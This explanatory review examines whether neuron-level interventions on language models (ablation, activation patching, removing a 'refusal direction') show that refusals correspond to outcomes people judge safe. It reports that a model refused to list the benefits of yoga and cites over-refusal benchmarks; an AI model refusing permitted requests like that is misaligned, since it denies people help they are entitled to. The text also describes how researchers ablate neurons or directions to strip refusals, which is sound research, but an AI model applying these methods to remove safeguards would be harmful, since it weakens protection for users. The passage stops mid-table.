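# Can Neuron-Level Interventions Show That a Model's Refusals Lead to Outcomes People Judge Safe?

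## What a neuron intervention changes and what a safety claim requires

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them further to follow most instructions but decline some, such as requests for help with fraud. A reply that declines is called a refusal, and the refusal rate is the share of prompts that get one. Refusals are the most visible product of safety training, so researchers who study the inside of these models have looked for the parts that produce refusals. If researchers have access to a model's internal numbers, they can change a small part of the computation and make refusals disappear, or appear where there were none before.

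A neuron intervention experiment identifies something that controls whether a model refuses. It does not show whether the replies that replace the refusal are harmful, or whether people would have wanted the model to refuse. The first depends on the content of the replies and the second on readers' judgement, so researchers have to measure both separately from the intervention.

### Neurons, directions and how researchers edit them

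A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately.

The word "neuron" can refer to almost any single number inside a network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, use it for one hidden unit in the MLP, and it has that meaning throughout what follows. At each token the neuron takes a numerical value, its activation. The MLP multiplies the activation by a fixed vector that belongs to the neuron and adds up the results for all neurons, so that its output at a token is

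a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where a is an activation and v is that neuron's vector. A neuron with a large activation moves the token's internal state a long way along its own vector, and a neuron at zero contributes nothing. There are a great many of them. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Chen and colleagues studied, 20,000 neurons are about 5.7 per cent of the total, which puts the total near 350,000.

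The crudest edit is ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution. Researchers usually set the activation to zero. They can also set it to its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network. Amplification instead scales the activation up. With any such edit, the experimenter scores the edited model's replies.

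Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Ablating a component on the Colosseum prompt may spoil the answer whether the component carries the fact that the sentence is in English, that it is about a place, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching in the activation from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the two sentences. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to the method for non-experts, describes the procedure as three runs, one on each prompt and a third with the activation replaced. If the third run's output shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation carried the information about the landmark, and if the output doesn't change, that information was elsewhere in the model.

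But a refusal is a whole reply, so a one-word completion is a poor model of it. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the patch at every new token, copying the activations from a safety-trained version of a model into a version without that training.

Some interventions edit a direction spread over many units rather than a single neuron. Most current work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average internal state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They called the resulting vector the refusal direction. Ablating it removes the part of the internal state that lies along it, and adding it shifts the state further along it. Across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablation lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful instructions, and addition produced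 refusals on a set of 100 harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga can be dangerous.

All of these edits act on the text that the model writes, but some of a commercial assistant's refusals may come from elsewhere. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals written by the model from a classifier that stops the request and a filter that removes the finished answer. On one set of borderline but benign prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4 per cent, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2 per cent. A neuron study of such a product could explain at most the refusals that the model wrote.

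### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Interpretability researchers use these words more narrowly than philosophers do. They call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour go away, and sufficient if inserting it makes the behaviour appear. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests internal features for sufficiency by injecting them into neutral inputs, and for necessity by deleting them from inputs that already show the relation.

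Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If a model refuses only when components A and B are both active, removing either one stops the refusal, so each is necessary, but inserting A alone does nothing. If either component is enough, inserting A produces a refusal, but removing A changes nothing while B is still active. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two toy circuits to show why the direction of a patching experiment matters. They also note that real models contain backup components that partly compensate for an ablation. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

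Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, add that the effect activation patching assigns to one component also includes its interactions with others. In the small GPT-2 model they examined, components whose importance depended on the state of other components looked either unimportant or more important than they were. So if ablating one neuron doesn't change a model's refusals, that is weak evidence that the neuron plays no part in them.

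Later work has also complicated the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) reviews findings from 2025 that families of directions can each mediate refusal, and that a model's internal representation of harmfulness can be separated from its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, but other refusal components remained after an ablation. So the safest reading of "necessary" in the 2024 result is that removing this direction lowered refusals in these models, on these prompts. That is enough for the measurement question, because the difficulty of linking refusals to outcomes people judge safe would remain even if the direction were unique and removing it eliminated every refusal.

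### Three claims about a neuron and a refusal

A component is always necessary or sufficient *for* something, and the something is whatever the experimenter scored. Writers on refusals move between three claims that differ on this point:

- The refusal-wording claim: the neuron controls whether the reply reads as a refusal.
- The harmful-delivery claim: the neuron controls whether the reply delivers harmful content.
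- The human-agreement claim: the model's refusals match what people judge harmful.

Testing the refusal-wording claim requires only a rule for recognising refusals. Testing the harmful-delivery claim requires judging what the reply contains. Testing the human-agreement claim requires people to judge both the requests and the replies. The requests must include harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

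*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation p(y | do(h := h̃)) for the distribution of an outcome y when the experimenter sets the internal state h to a chosen value h̃. The "do" means that h is set rather than merely observed. In the paper's running example, y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. An experiment that measures this y supports the claim that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new attacks on the model.

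In a pilot exercise, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not call the findings unreliable. They worry mainly about the kind of evidence, such as a correlation presented as a cause. The gap between the refusal-wording claim and the harmful-delivery claim comes instead from the choice of outcome. The researchers measured the wording of the responses (y) and did not score their content, so even a causal, well-controlled and reproducible experiment supports only the claim about wording.

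Arditi and colleagues measured refusal and safety separately. Their refusal score checks whether the reply contains a stock phrase of apology or inability. Their safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to label harmful text. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about whether the intervention changes refusal wording, and evidence about whether the model delivers harmful content to the extent that one trusts the classifier. It doesn't test whether people would judge the replies safe, since the harmful and harmless instructions came from ready-made lists and no human raters scored the replies.

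When a model does not refuse a harmful request, it often complies. The claims are still worth keeping apart, because the appendix to the same paper contains replies for which the two scores disagree, in both directions.

### Four kinds of reply

The table shows the four combinations of the two outcomes. The fraud request is made up, and the other examples are based on cases in Arditi and colleagues.

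| | People judge the reply harmful | People judge the reply not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The reply refuses | Asked for a fake charity appeal, the model states that it cannot assist with fraud, then supplies a usable appeal anyway | Asked for the same appeal, the model declines and stops. Over-refusal falls here too: asked about the benefits of yoga, the model declines |
| The reply does not refuse | Asked for an article that falsely accuses a politician of drug addiction, the model writes it | Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the model explains that the Earth is round |

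The bottom left cell is harmful compliance, which is what most people picture when a model's refusals are switched off. The bottom right cell is more varied than the flat-Earth example suggests. When Arditi and colleagues asked one edited model for bomb-making instructions, it listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are ingredients for a bath product rather than an explosive, and the classifier labelled the reply safe. This cell also includes degenerate output, the repetitive or incoherent text that a model produces when an intervention has damaged it. The edited models mostly kept their accuracy on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which is evidence against gross damage in that case, though Arditi and colleagues consider every available measure of coherence flawed.

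Some developers now aim for the bottom right cell. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give general, non-operational guidance on requests that it can safely answer only in part. Such replies are neither refusals nor harmful compliance, so the more of them a model gives, the less its refusal rate indicates about its safety.

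Replies in the top left cell do occur, though they look paradoxical. One edited model in the 2024 paper wrote that it could not help with unauthorised access to a facility and then outlined how to gain it. A phrase-matching rule counts that reply as a refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in English and Somali, counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, checks only the first 20 characters of the output for refusal phrases, so it would miss an apology later in the reply. The same text can therefore fall in different rows under different rules, and two studies that both report a "refusal rate" may have counted different things.

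The top right cell contains both the refusal of a fraudulent request and the refusal to discuss yoga. The two replies may be indistinguishable, since both decline and neither is harmful. The difference is whether people judge the *request* harmless. The four cells are enough for the harmful-delivery claim, but the human-agreement claim also requires this judgement about the request.

### From the refusal rate to the rate of harm

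The arithmetic that connects the cells is short. For any set of requests,

P(harm) = P(harm | not refused) × P(not refused) + P(harm | refused) × P(refused)

P(harm) is the share of replies that people judge harmful. P(harm | not refused) is the same share among replies that do not refuse, and P(harm | refused) is the share among those that refuse. After an ablation, every term must be measured on the edited model. A study that reports only a refusal rate has measured P(refused) and therefore P(not refused), but the two conditional terms are still unknown.

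*UniSAFE* splits each model's share of non-harmful outputs into refusals and what it calls pure safe generation. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful share than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of GPT-5's non-harmful outputs were refusals. The same non-harmful share can therefore combine refusals and safe generation in quite different proportions, and an intervention on refusals would affect some of these mixtures far more than others.

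The labels in two datasets that developers use to train safety classifiers put P(harm | refused) near zero, but that estimate may not apply to a model whose neurons a researcher has edited. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one dataset all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful", and in the other 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful". Datasets of this kind often take their harmless replies from safety-trained models and their harmful ones from models without that training. Neither source resembles a model edited partway through the process that produces refusals.

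The classifiers also seem to learn the pattern. Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal sentence at the start of 282 replies already labelled harmful. In 37.7 per cent of cases, at least one of three such sentences changed the classifier WildGuard's label from harmful to harmless, compared with 0.7 per cent for control sentences that expressed no refusal. An automated judge with this weakness will undercount harmful replies that begin with a refusal, which the second half of the identity is meant to include.

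The same refusal rate can go with different outcomes, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers give a model 100 harmful requests. Before ablation, the model refuses 90, and people judge 4 of the 100 replies harmful, none of them refusals. The researchers ablate some neurons, and the model then refuses 20. Both outcomes in the lower rows are consistent with that drop.

| Invented example | Refusals | Harmful replies among refusals | Harmful replies among non-refusals | Harmful replies in all |
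|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 90 | 0 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| After ablation, outcome A | 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 80 | 3 |
| After ablation, outcome B | 20 | 2 of 20 | 73 of 80 | 75 |

In outcome A, the identity gives 3/80 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.03. Refusals have fallen by 70, but there is also one fewer harmful reply. This could happen if the ablation broke the model and made most of the 80 replies that aren't refusals rambling or irrelevant. In outcome B, the identity gives 73/80 × 0.80 + 2/20 × 0.20 = 0.75, so the edited model gives harmful content in response to three requests in four. A paper that reported only the fall from 90 refusals to 20 would present the same result for both outcomes. A refusal rate of 20 per cent establishes only that at most 80 replies are harmful, and even that holds only if no refusal contains harmful content.

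The researchers also cannot use the rate of harmful responses before the ablation to estimate the number after it. Four of the 10 original non-refusals were harmful, and the same proportion of 80 would be 32. But the unedited model answered those 10 requests, and they may well have been the mildest of the 100. It refused the other 70, so there is no reason to expect the same proportion among them. The ablation may also have changed how the model answers.

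Even with the content scored, outcome B supports the harmful-delivery claim only for the edit. It does not establish that the refusals had been holding back about 70 harmful replies, because the 75 came from the edited model. The unedited model might have written something else had it not refused, such as a vague answer or a warning. How much harm the refusals prevented in ordinary use is therefore a further inference. Joshi and colleagues class questions of this form as counterfactual: they concern what would have happened in the same case under a different condition, and the answer depends on assumptions about what else stays fixed.

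### Refusals that people would not want

The invented example contains only harmful requests, so it cannot be used to test the human-agreement claim. To test that claim, researchers add benign requests that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two common collections of them, OR-Bench and XSTest, and counts both direct and indirect refusals as over-refusal. Refusal rates can depend heavily on the collection. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, recent commercial models wrote refusals to between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the XSTest prompts, but to between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer set that its makers designed to be harder.

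*EmoRSS* (2026) tests an intervention against refusals of emotionally worded but benign requests, and it illustrates why a study should include both benign and harmful requests. The intervention substantially reduced benign refusals in two open models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed level in one model and rose from 0.52 to 2.08 per cent in the other, a small increase that a report on benign refusals alone would not have shown. The refusal rate also did not count replies that acknowledged the user's feelings but never answered the question. Among 128 benign requests, annotators counted 98 substantive answers from the first model before the intervention and 112 after it.

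Human raters can also judge two models about equally safe when one flatly refuses far less often. Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with an otherwise matched model trained to give safe output. Three to five reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated each pair of replies from 0 to 3 for the risk of enabling harm. They rated 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's replies in the safe half of the scale, and 90 per cent of the other model's. They chose the refusal-trained model's reply as more helpful 30 per cent of the time, and the other model's 53 per cent of the time.

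## Neuron ablations scored by keywords and automated ratings

Human ratings like OpenAI's take time, and researchers who ablate neurons have mostly used software to score the replies instead. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) used a keyword rule to count their edited models' refusals and a language model to rate how harmful the replies were. Refusals fell sharply, but the harm ratings rose much less, especially in one of the two model families.

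### Choosing neurons by their average activation

Herring and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones and recorded the activations. For every neuron they computed

δ = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on benign prompts)

and kept the small fraction of neurons for which δ was furthest from zero. Arditi and colleagues obtained their refusal direction by the same subtraction, applied to the model's whole internal state instead of to single neurons.

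A large δ shows only a correlation. Harmful and benign requests differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness, so a neuron that responds to words about crime could have a large δ and play no part in refusing. Herring and colleagues therefore ablated the chosen neurons to test whether they cause refusals. They do not report ablating an equal number of randomly chosen neurons as a control. Chen and colleagues included this control in 2024 and found that it had no effect on safety in their models. Without it, the experiment is weaker evidence that the effect is specific to neurons with a large δ.

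The study covers 16 models from Meta's Llama 3 series and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Eight are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other eight are their instruct versions, trained further to act as chat assistants. The test prompts are the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

### Refusals before and after the ablation

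The table gives the refusal rates of the eight instruct models by the keyword count.

| Instruct model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 56 | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 37 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 56 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 68 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 81 | 87% |
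| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 32 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 85 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 70 | 90% |

On average, the refusal rate fell by about 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. Two of the eight models fell short of the reduction of over 50 per cent claimed in the abstract. Llama-3.2-3B still refused 47 of 100 prompts, when halving its refusals would have left 42. That shortfall may be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 10 either way. Chance is a less likely explanation for Qwen2.5-3B, which still refused 58 requests when halving would have left 45.

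In a separate set of runs on the same benchmark, all eight refusal rates did fall by more than half. But the unedited models also behaved differently in those runs. Llama-3.2-1B refused 43.4 per cent of the prompts before any edit, compared with 90 per cent in the table, and Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.6 per cent, compared with 84. Herring and colleagues attribute this to having selected the neurons for those runs from a smaller set of examples. But the choice of neurons cannot affect a model before anyone edits it, so something else must have varied, perhaps the length of the replies or the wording of the instructions around each prompt. Refusals fell in every model in both sets of runs, so the direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain.

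The base models' results also make it unclear what the keyword count measures. The paper concludes that ablation changes the content of a base model's text but not its refusals, and most of the base models rarely refused even before ablation. However, the rate for the Qwen2.5-72B base model fell from 35.4 to 21.2 per cent, a relative fall of 40 per cent, which is larger than the one for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B in the table. Either the ablation did affect refusals in this base model, or a keyword match in a base model's text is not really a refusal. A base model might, for instance, continue a prompt as a conversation between two people in which one of them apologises.

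### A small rise in rated harm

Herring and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3.3 70B rate each reply for harmfulness, deception and dangerousness. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (compliance). After the ablation, the scores rose by an average of 6 per cent in the Llama models and 31 per cent in the Qwen models.

"Per cent" here could mean a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If the average score before the ablation was 0.10, a relative rise of 6 per cent would take it to 0.106, whereas a rise of 6 percentage points, or 0.06, would take it to 0.16. The paper does not give the scores before and after, so readers cannot tell which is meant. The percentage-point reading gives the larger effect, because 6 per cent of a score that cannot exceed 1 is at most 0.06.

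Even on that reading, the rise in the Llama models is small for such a large fall in refusals. Suppose that the whole rise came from replies that no longer counted as refusals, and that all other replies kept their scores. The average gain for each of those replies would then be

0.06 / 0.54 ≈ 0.11 in the Llama models, and 0.31 / 0.67 ≈ 0.46 in the Qwen models.

A reply that changed from a plain refusal to full compliance would gain 1.

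One possible explanation is that the edited Llama models stopped apologising but didn't give much of what the prompts asked for, so most of their new replies neither refused nor did harm. The models may also have kept refusing in words that the rating model detected but the keyword rule missed, in which case refusals actually fell by less than 54 points. Or the scores may not have been close to 0 before the ablation. A rating model might give a refusal some points for danger because the request was dangerous, which would leave the score less room to rise.

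The rubric may also have lowered the scores. Souly and colleagues' original StrongREJECT rubric (2024) measures whether a reply refuses and, if it does not, how specific and convincing it is. Herring and colleagues say they used it, but the three qualities they list are harmfulness, danger and deceptiveness. Accurate instructions for a crime are harmful and dangerous but not deceptive, so if the three ratings count equally, a reply that fully answered the request could score only about two thirds. A complete answer to a fairly mild question, such as how to pick a lock, could also rate low for danger. Neither reply would lose points for this under the original rubric. The 6 and 31 per cent are therefore not comparable with StrongREJECT scores in other papers.

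These explanations have quite different implications for safety, and the averages don't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, someone would have to sort the replies by content, as the researchers did in a separate study of fifty neurons.

### What a keyword rule counts

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) prints its keyword rule in full. The rule converts a reply to lower case and counts it as a refusal if it contains any of ten strings, including "i'm sorry", "i cannot" and "advise against". The rule is easy to run and reproduce, but it misses refusals such as "That is illegal and I won't do it", which contains none of the ten strings. It also counts any reply containing "I can't stress enough how simple this is" as a refusal, because "i can't" is one of the strings.

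*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a study of ways to detect harmful requests from a model's internal state, examined the openings of twelve replies that string matching had counted as answers. Two were refusals phrased in ways the matching missed. In one, a user asked for statistics to support an insulting stereotype about blonde people, and the model replied that there was no credible scientific evidence for it. About half were answers with hedges or disclaimers, or answers to a sanitised version of the request. Only three or four complied outright. The researchers picked the twelve from cases where an internal monitor flagged the prompt but the model showed little sign of refusing at its first token, so the proportions do not apply to replies in general, but they show that a keyword rule can count very different replies as "not refused".

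In an ablation experiment, the result is a difference between two counts, and errors can distort it in a way that is easy to miss. Let p be the true share of refusals, s the share of those refusals that the rule detects, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as refusals. The rule then gives a refusal rate of

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

If s and f are the same before and after the ablation, the measured fall is (s − f) times the true fall. The rule then understates the effect but doesn't create one. If the ablation changes how the model phrases its refusals, s changes too. Suppose an unedited model refuses 90 of 100 requests, each with a stock apology, and the edited model refuses 60, only half of them with a stock apology. If f is zero, the measured refusal rate drops from 90 to 30 per cent, which is twice the true fall.

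Evidence suggests that editing a model affects how well keyword counts work. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) labelled the same replies with a list of 33 refusal phrases and with the classifier WildGuard. "Abliteration" is a nickname for editing refusals out of a model. The two labels differed for about 8 per cent of replies from unedited models and about 28 per cent of those from edited models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.39 for the edited ones.

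The overall refusal rates understate this disagreement because many of the differences cancelled out. Keywords put the edited models' refusal rate at 39.9 per cent, and WildGuard put it at 31.5 per cent. But 7,503 replies counted as refusals only by keywords, and 4,059 only by WildGuard. This is partly because edited models often write a long answer with a disclaimer near the end, which matches the keyword list even though WildGuard treats the answer as compliance. When Young counted keywords in only the first 100 tokens, the two averages were almost equal, but the rates for individual models still differed by several points. Young has no human labels for these replies, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more often right.

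### Broken text and the measure of quality

Keyword counts become even less reliable when an intervention damages the model. Herring and colleagues compared their ablation with contrastive activation addition, an existing method that shifts the model's whole internal state along a direction. At full strength, it broke several of the models. The keyword rule still counted 98 per cent of the replies from Qwen2.5-72B as refusals, up from 65.7 per cent before the intervention, and every reply from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Herring and colleagues explain that the classifier had flagged degenerate outputs as refusals. Someone who saw only the refusal rates would conclude that the intervention had made the larger model more cautious.

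The same kind of damage can produce the opposite error. For four other models, the existing method at full strength reduced the refusal rate to zero, but three of these had quality scores below 0.6, which indicates very repetitive text. Calling that text compliance would be as wrong as calling the other models' text refusal. The rule counts a damaged model's repetitive output as a refusal if the repeated phrase is an apology, and as an answer otherwise.

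The quality score is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of n-grams (short sequences of consecutive words) in the reply that are repeats. After the neuron ablation, every instruct model scored at least 0.969. This is good evidence that the models were not repeating text in loops, but we can infer very little from it about what the text contained. A polite refusal would score close to 1, as would an essay on an unrelated subject or the list of bath-product ingredients that one of Arditi and colleagues' models gave when asked about bombs. The score can even miss degenerate output. Under the existing method, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the highest quality score of the eight models, 0.888, yet the paper gives it as an example of a model whose output had degenerated.

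Herring and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy stayed within one point of the unedited models at every strength of the neuron ablation, so general damage is unlikely. But they describe the edited models' replies as "useful" as well as coherent, and neither test shows usefulness, because MMLU doesn't cover the harmful prompts and the repetition score doesn't measure meaning. The only other evidence is a few short extracts from replies to a question about picking a lock. The paper marks the edited Llama model's reply as compliance and the edited Qwen model's as partial. It reports no human ratings of any replies, and no human judgement of whether the model should have refused the lock question.

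### Scoring the content with a trained model

Other neuron studies have scored the content of replies directly. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used a cost model, a language model trained to give safer replies lower scores. They sampled 200 prompts from each of their safety benchmarks and cut the replies off at 128 tokens. Their main result was that patching about 5 per cent of a model's neurons could restore 90 per cent of its safety performance, measured by the average score.

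This average is hard to translate into a number of harmful replies. On one benchmark, patching moved the average for a Llama 2 model without safety training from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained version's −11.8. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues label replies as harmful if they score above zero, and by that standard the model's average was already in the harmless range before the patch. The average can drop because harmful replies become harmless or because harmless replies become more emphatic refusals, and only the first change prevents harm. The 128-token limit is also a concern, because the score leaves out anything that comes after a cautious opening paragraph.

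Chen and colleagues checked the cost model against GPT-4, which scored the same replies for harmlessness. The correlation was −0.77 (negative because a higher cost means a less safe reply), so the two sets of scores share about 59 per cent of their variance. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that the cost model agrees with people, but they used no human raters in their own evaluation. The two models could both make the same mistakes even though their scores agree.

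In *SafeNeuron*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to stay safe even after someone removed the neurons its refusals depend on. They identified neurons that were more active on harmful prompts, kept these fixed, and trained the rest of the model to prefer safe replies, so that it would develop backups. To test the result, they removed the identified neurons and gave the model the 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. Instead of StrongREJECT's rubric, they used Llama Guard 3, a later version of the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used, to label each reply as harmful or not. The table shows the number of harmful replies for four of the models.

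| Model | Original model | Original, neurons removed | After SafeNeuron training | After SafeNeuron training, neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 210 | 1 | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 176 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 279 | 0 | 183 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 270 | 0 | 56 |

Keeping neurons fixed accounts for more of the improvement in some models than in others. With conventional safety training, Llama-3.2-3B gave 22 harmful replies after the removal, almost the same as with SafeNeuron, whereas Qwen2.5-14B gave 255. A small DeepSeek model gave 278 harmful replies before the removal and 263 after it, presumably because it had so few refusals to lose. This decrease contradicts the paper's statement that removing the neurons increased harmful replies in every model.

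These counts are relevant to the puzzling Llama ratings because Herring and colleagues tested the same two small Llama models. With the neurons removed, Llama Guard 3 labelled 67 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B's replies harmful, up from 3 per cent. The comparison cannot explain the rise of only 6 per cent, because the studies used different neurons, prompts and judges. It does make one explanation less plausible, that small Llama models cannot give harmful answers once they stop refusing.

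A harm classifier is a better outcome measure than a keyword count for the harmful-delivery claim, but Wang and colleagues rely on a single classifier and report no human ratings. One of the two examples they print shows why human ratings would help. A user asks how to get away with plagiarism. The original model declines, while the model with neurons removed responds with a numbered list, which the paper presents as a shift from refusal to compliance. The list suggests rewording other people's work, but it also tells the user to cite sources properly, learn what counts as plagiarism to avoid it, and follow the institution's rules. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that reply is harmful. The other example, a template for a deceptive email about a bank account, is much less ambiguous.

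The study also does not establish whether the defended models refuse too much. Wang and colleagues state that their training preserves abilities "without over refusal", but they base this on tests of science, arithmetic and truthfulness, none of which consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also report no ability scores for the versions with neurons removed, so it is unclear how much of the remaining "safety" in those versions is degenerate output that the classifier labels harmless.

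Two further results indicate that models often, but not always, produce harmful content when they stop refusing. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports an average success rate above 90 per cent under both a language-model judge and a safety classifier. The judge checked only that replies were coherent and did not refuse, so the evidence of harm comes from the classifier. In Young's comparison, a harm classifier labelled 75.1 per cent of the edited models' non-refusals harmful, so about 17 per cent of all their replies were neither refusals nor labelled harmful.

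Human labels for a study of this size would not be especially expensive. The eight edited instruct models that Herring and colleagues ran on JailbreakBench produced about 800 replies. *SafeStart* (2026), which examines whether a technique for running models more cheaply makes them less safe, also uses Llama Guard 3 as its main judge, with another classifier as a check. Two annotators who did not know which version of the model had written each reply also labelled 587 replies, and they agreed on 97.3 per cent (kappa 0.93). For two of the models, under one test condition, the sample included both replies to every prompt on which the technique had changed the judge's label, so the annotators read the cases that produced the measured effect.

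## A neuron ablation in which the replies were sorted by content

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) removed fifty neurons from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba. They then gave it the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, and sorted its replies by content. By their count, most of the replies no longer contained the stock refusal, but only three complied with the request. They conclude that the fifty neurons control how the model words a refusal, not whether it refuses. Most of the examples in the paper support this, but the labels are uncertain, so the number of harmful replies could be well above three.

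### A score for the first token

Before the model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the likeliest to come next. Liu and colleagues picked a few tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", and a few that typically open an agreement, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Yes". Their measure of refusal, which they call the logit gap, is

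F = (average logit of the refusal tokens) − (average logit of the agreement tokens).

A positive F predicts a refusal, and a negative F predicts compliance. These predictions matched the replies of models from three families on 94 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts.

That check is less demanding than it sounds. Safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts, so a rule that always predicted a refusal would also usually be right. Qwen3-4B refused 14 of the 16 prompts that the researchers used to find the neurons, so the rule would be right on 88 per cent of them.

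Still, the first token is a reasonable shortcut for detecting refusals in an unedited model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that in two such models one or two opening tokens began the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. The shortcut also avoids the work of generating and reading full replies. Arditi and colleagues used a similar shortcut in 2024, although they considered it most accurate to generate the full reply and judge whether it refuses.

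### Removing, inserting and restoring the neurons

To choose the neurons, Liu and colleagues compared each neuron's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a slightly altered copy. They multiplied the change by how strongly the neuron's vector raises or lowers F, and kept the fifty neurons, out of about 350,000, with the largest products. They then ran three kinds of test.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
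|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removed the fifty neurons on harmful prompts | F fell by 64% |
| Control for necessity | Removed fifty random neurons from the same layers | F rose by 0.2% |
| Control for necessity | Removed fifty neurons from early layers | F fell by 0.7% |
| Sufficiency | Copied the neurons' activations from harmful prompts into benign ones | This explained 89.5% of the gap, and the model refused all 6 benign prompts |
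| Restoration | Put the original activations back on the altered prompts | F recovered to 107.7% of its original value |

A recovery above 100 per cent means restoring the neurons slightly overcompensated. The random controls, which Herring and colleagues did not report for their ablation, are good evidence that the effect is specific to these neurons. The effect also carried over to new prompts, 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. Removing the fifty neurons there lowered F by 56.6 per cent, and removing random neurons again changed it by only 0.2 per cent.

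The results are strong evidence about F, and Liu and colleagues accordingly call the neurons necessary and sufficient for the logit gap. But they also used F to choose the neurons. F is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final internal state, and each neuron adds its own contribution to that state, so removing a neuron largely subtracts its contribution from the sum. Using only the model's weights and activations, the researchers predicted that the sum would fall by 38.5 units, and it fell by 37.9. The tests therefore confirm that the neurons change the score used to choose them, but they are much weaker evidence about anything the model writes after the first token.

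### What the edited model wrote

Liu and colleagues compared the replies to the 520 AdvBench requests before and after the ablation, giving each reply one of four labels. A formulaic refusal declines in the usual first-person wording. A warning discusses the harm without complying, a compliant reply provides harmful content, and an "unclear" reply hedges. The table shows the replies that moved to each of the other three labels.

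| New label | Replies | Share of 520 | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without the refusal formula | 296 | 57% | Asked for a hacking tutorial, the model states that hacking is illegal and describes the legal consequences |
| Unclear | 96 | 18% | Asked for an article denying climate change, the model gives it a title and begins it |
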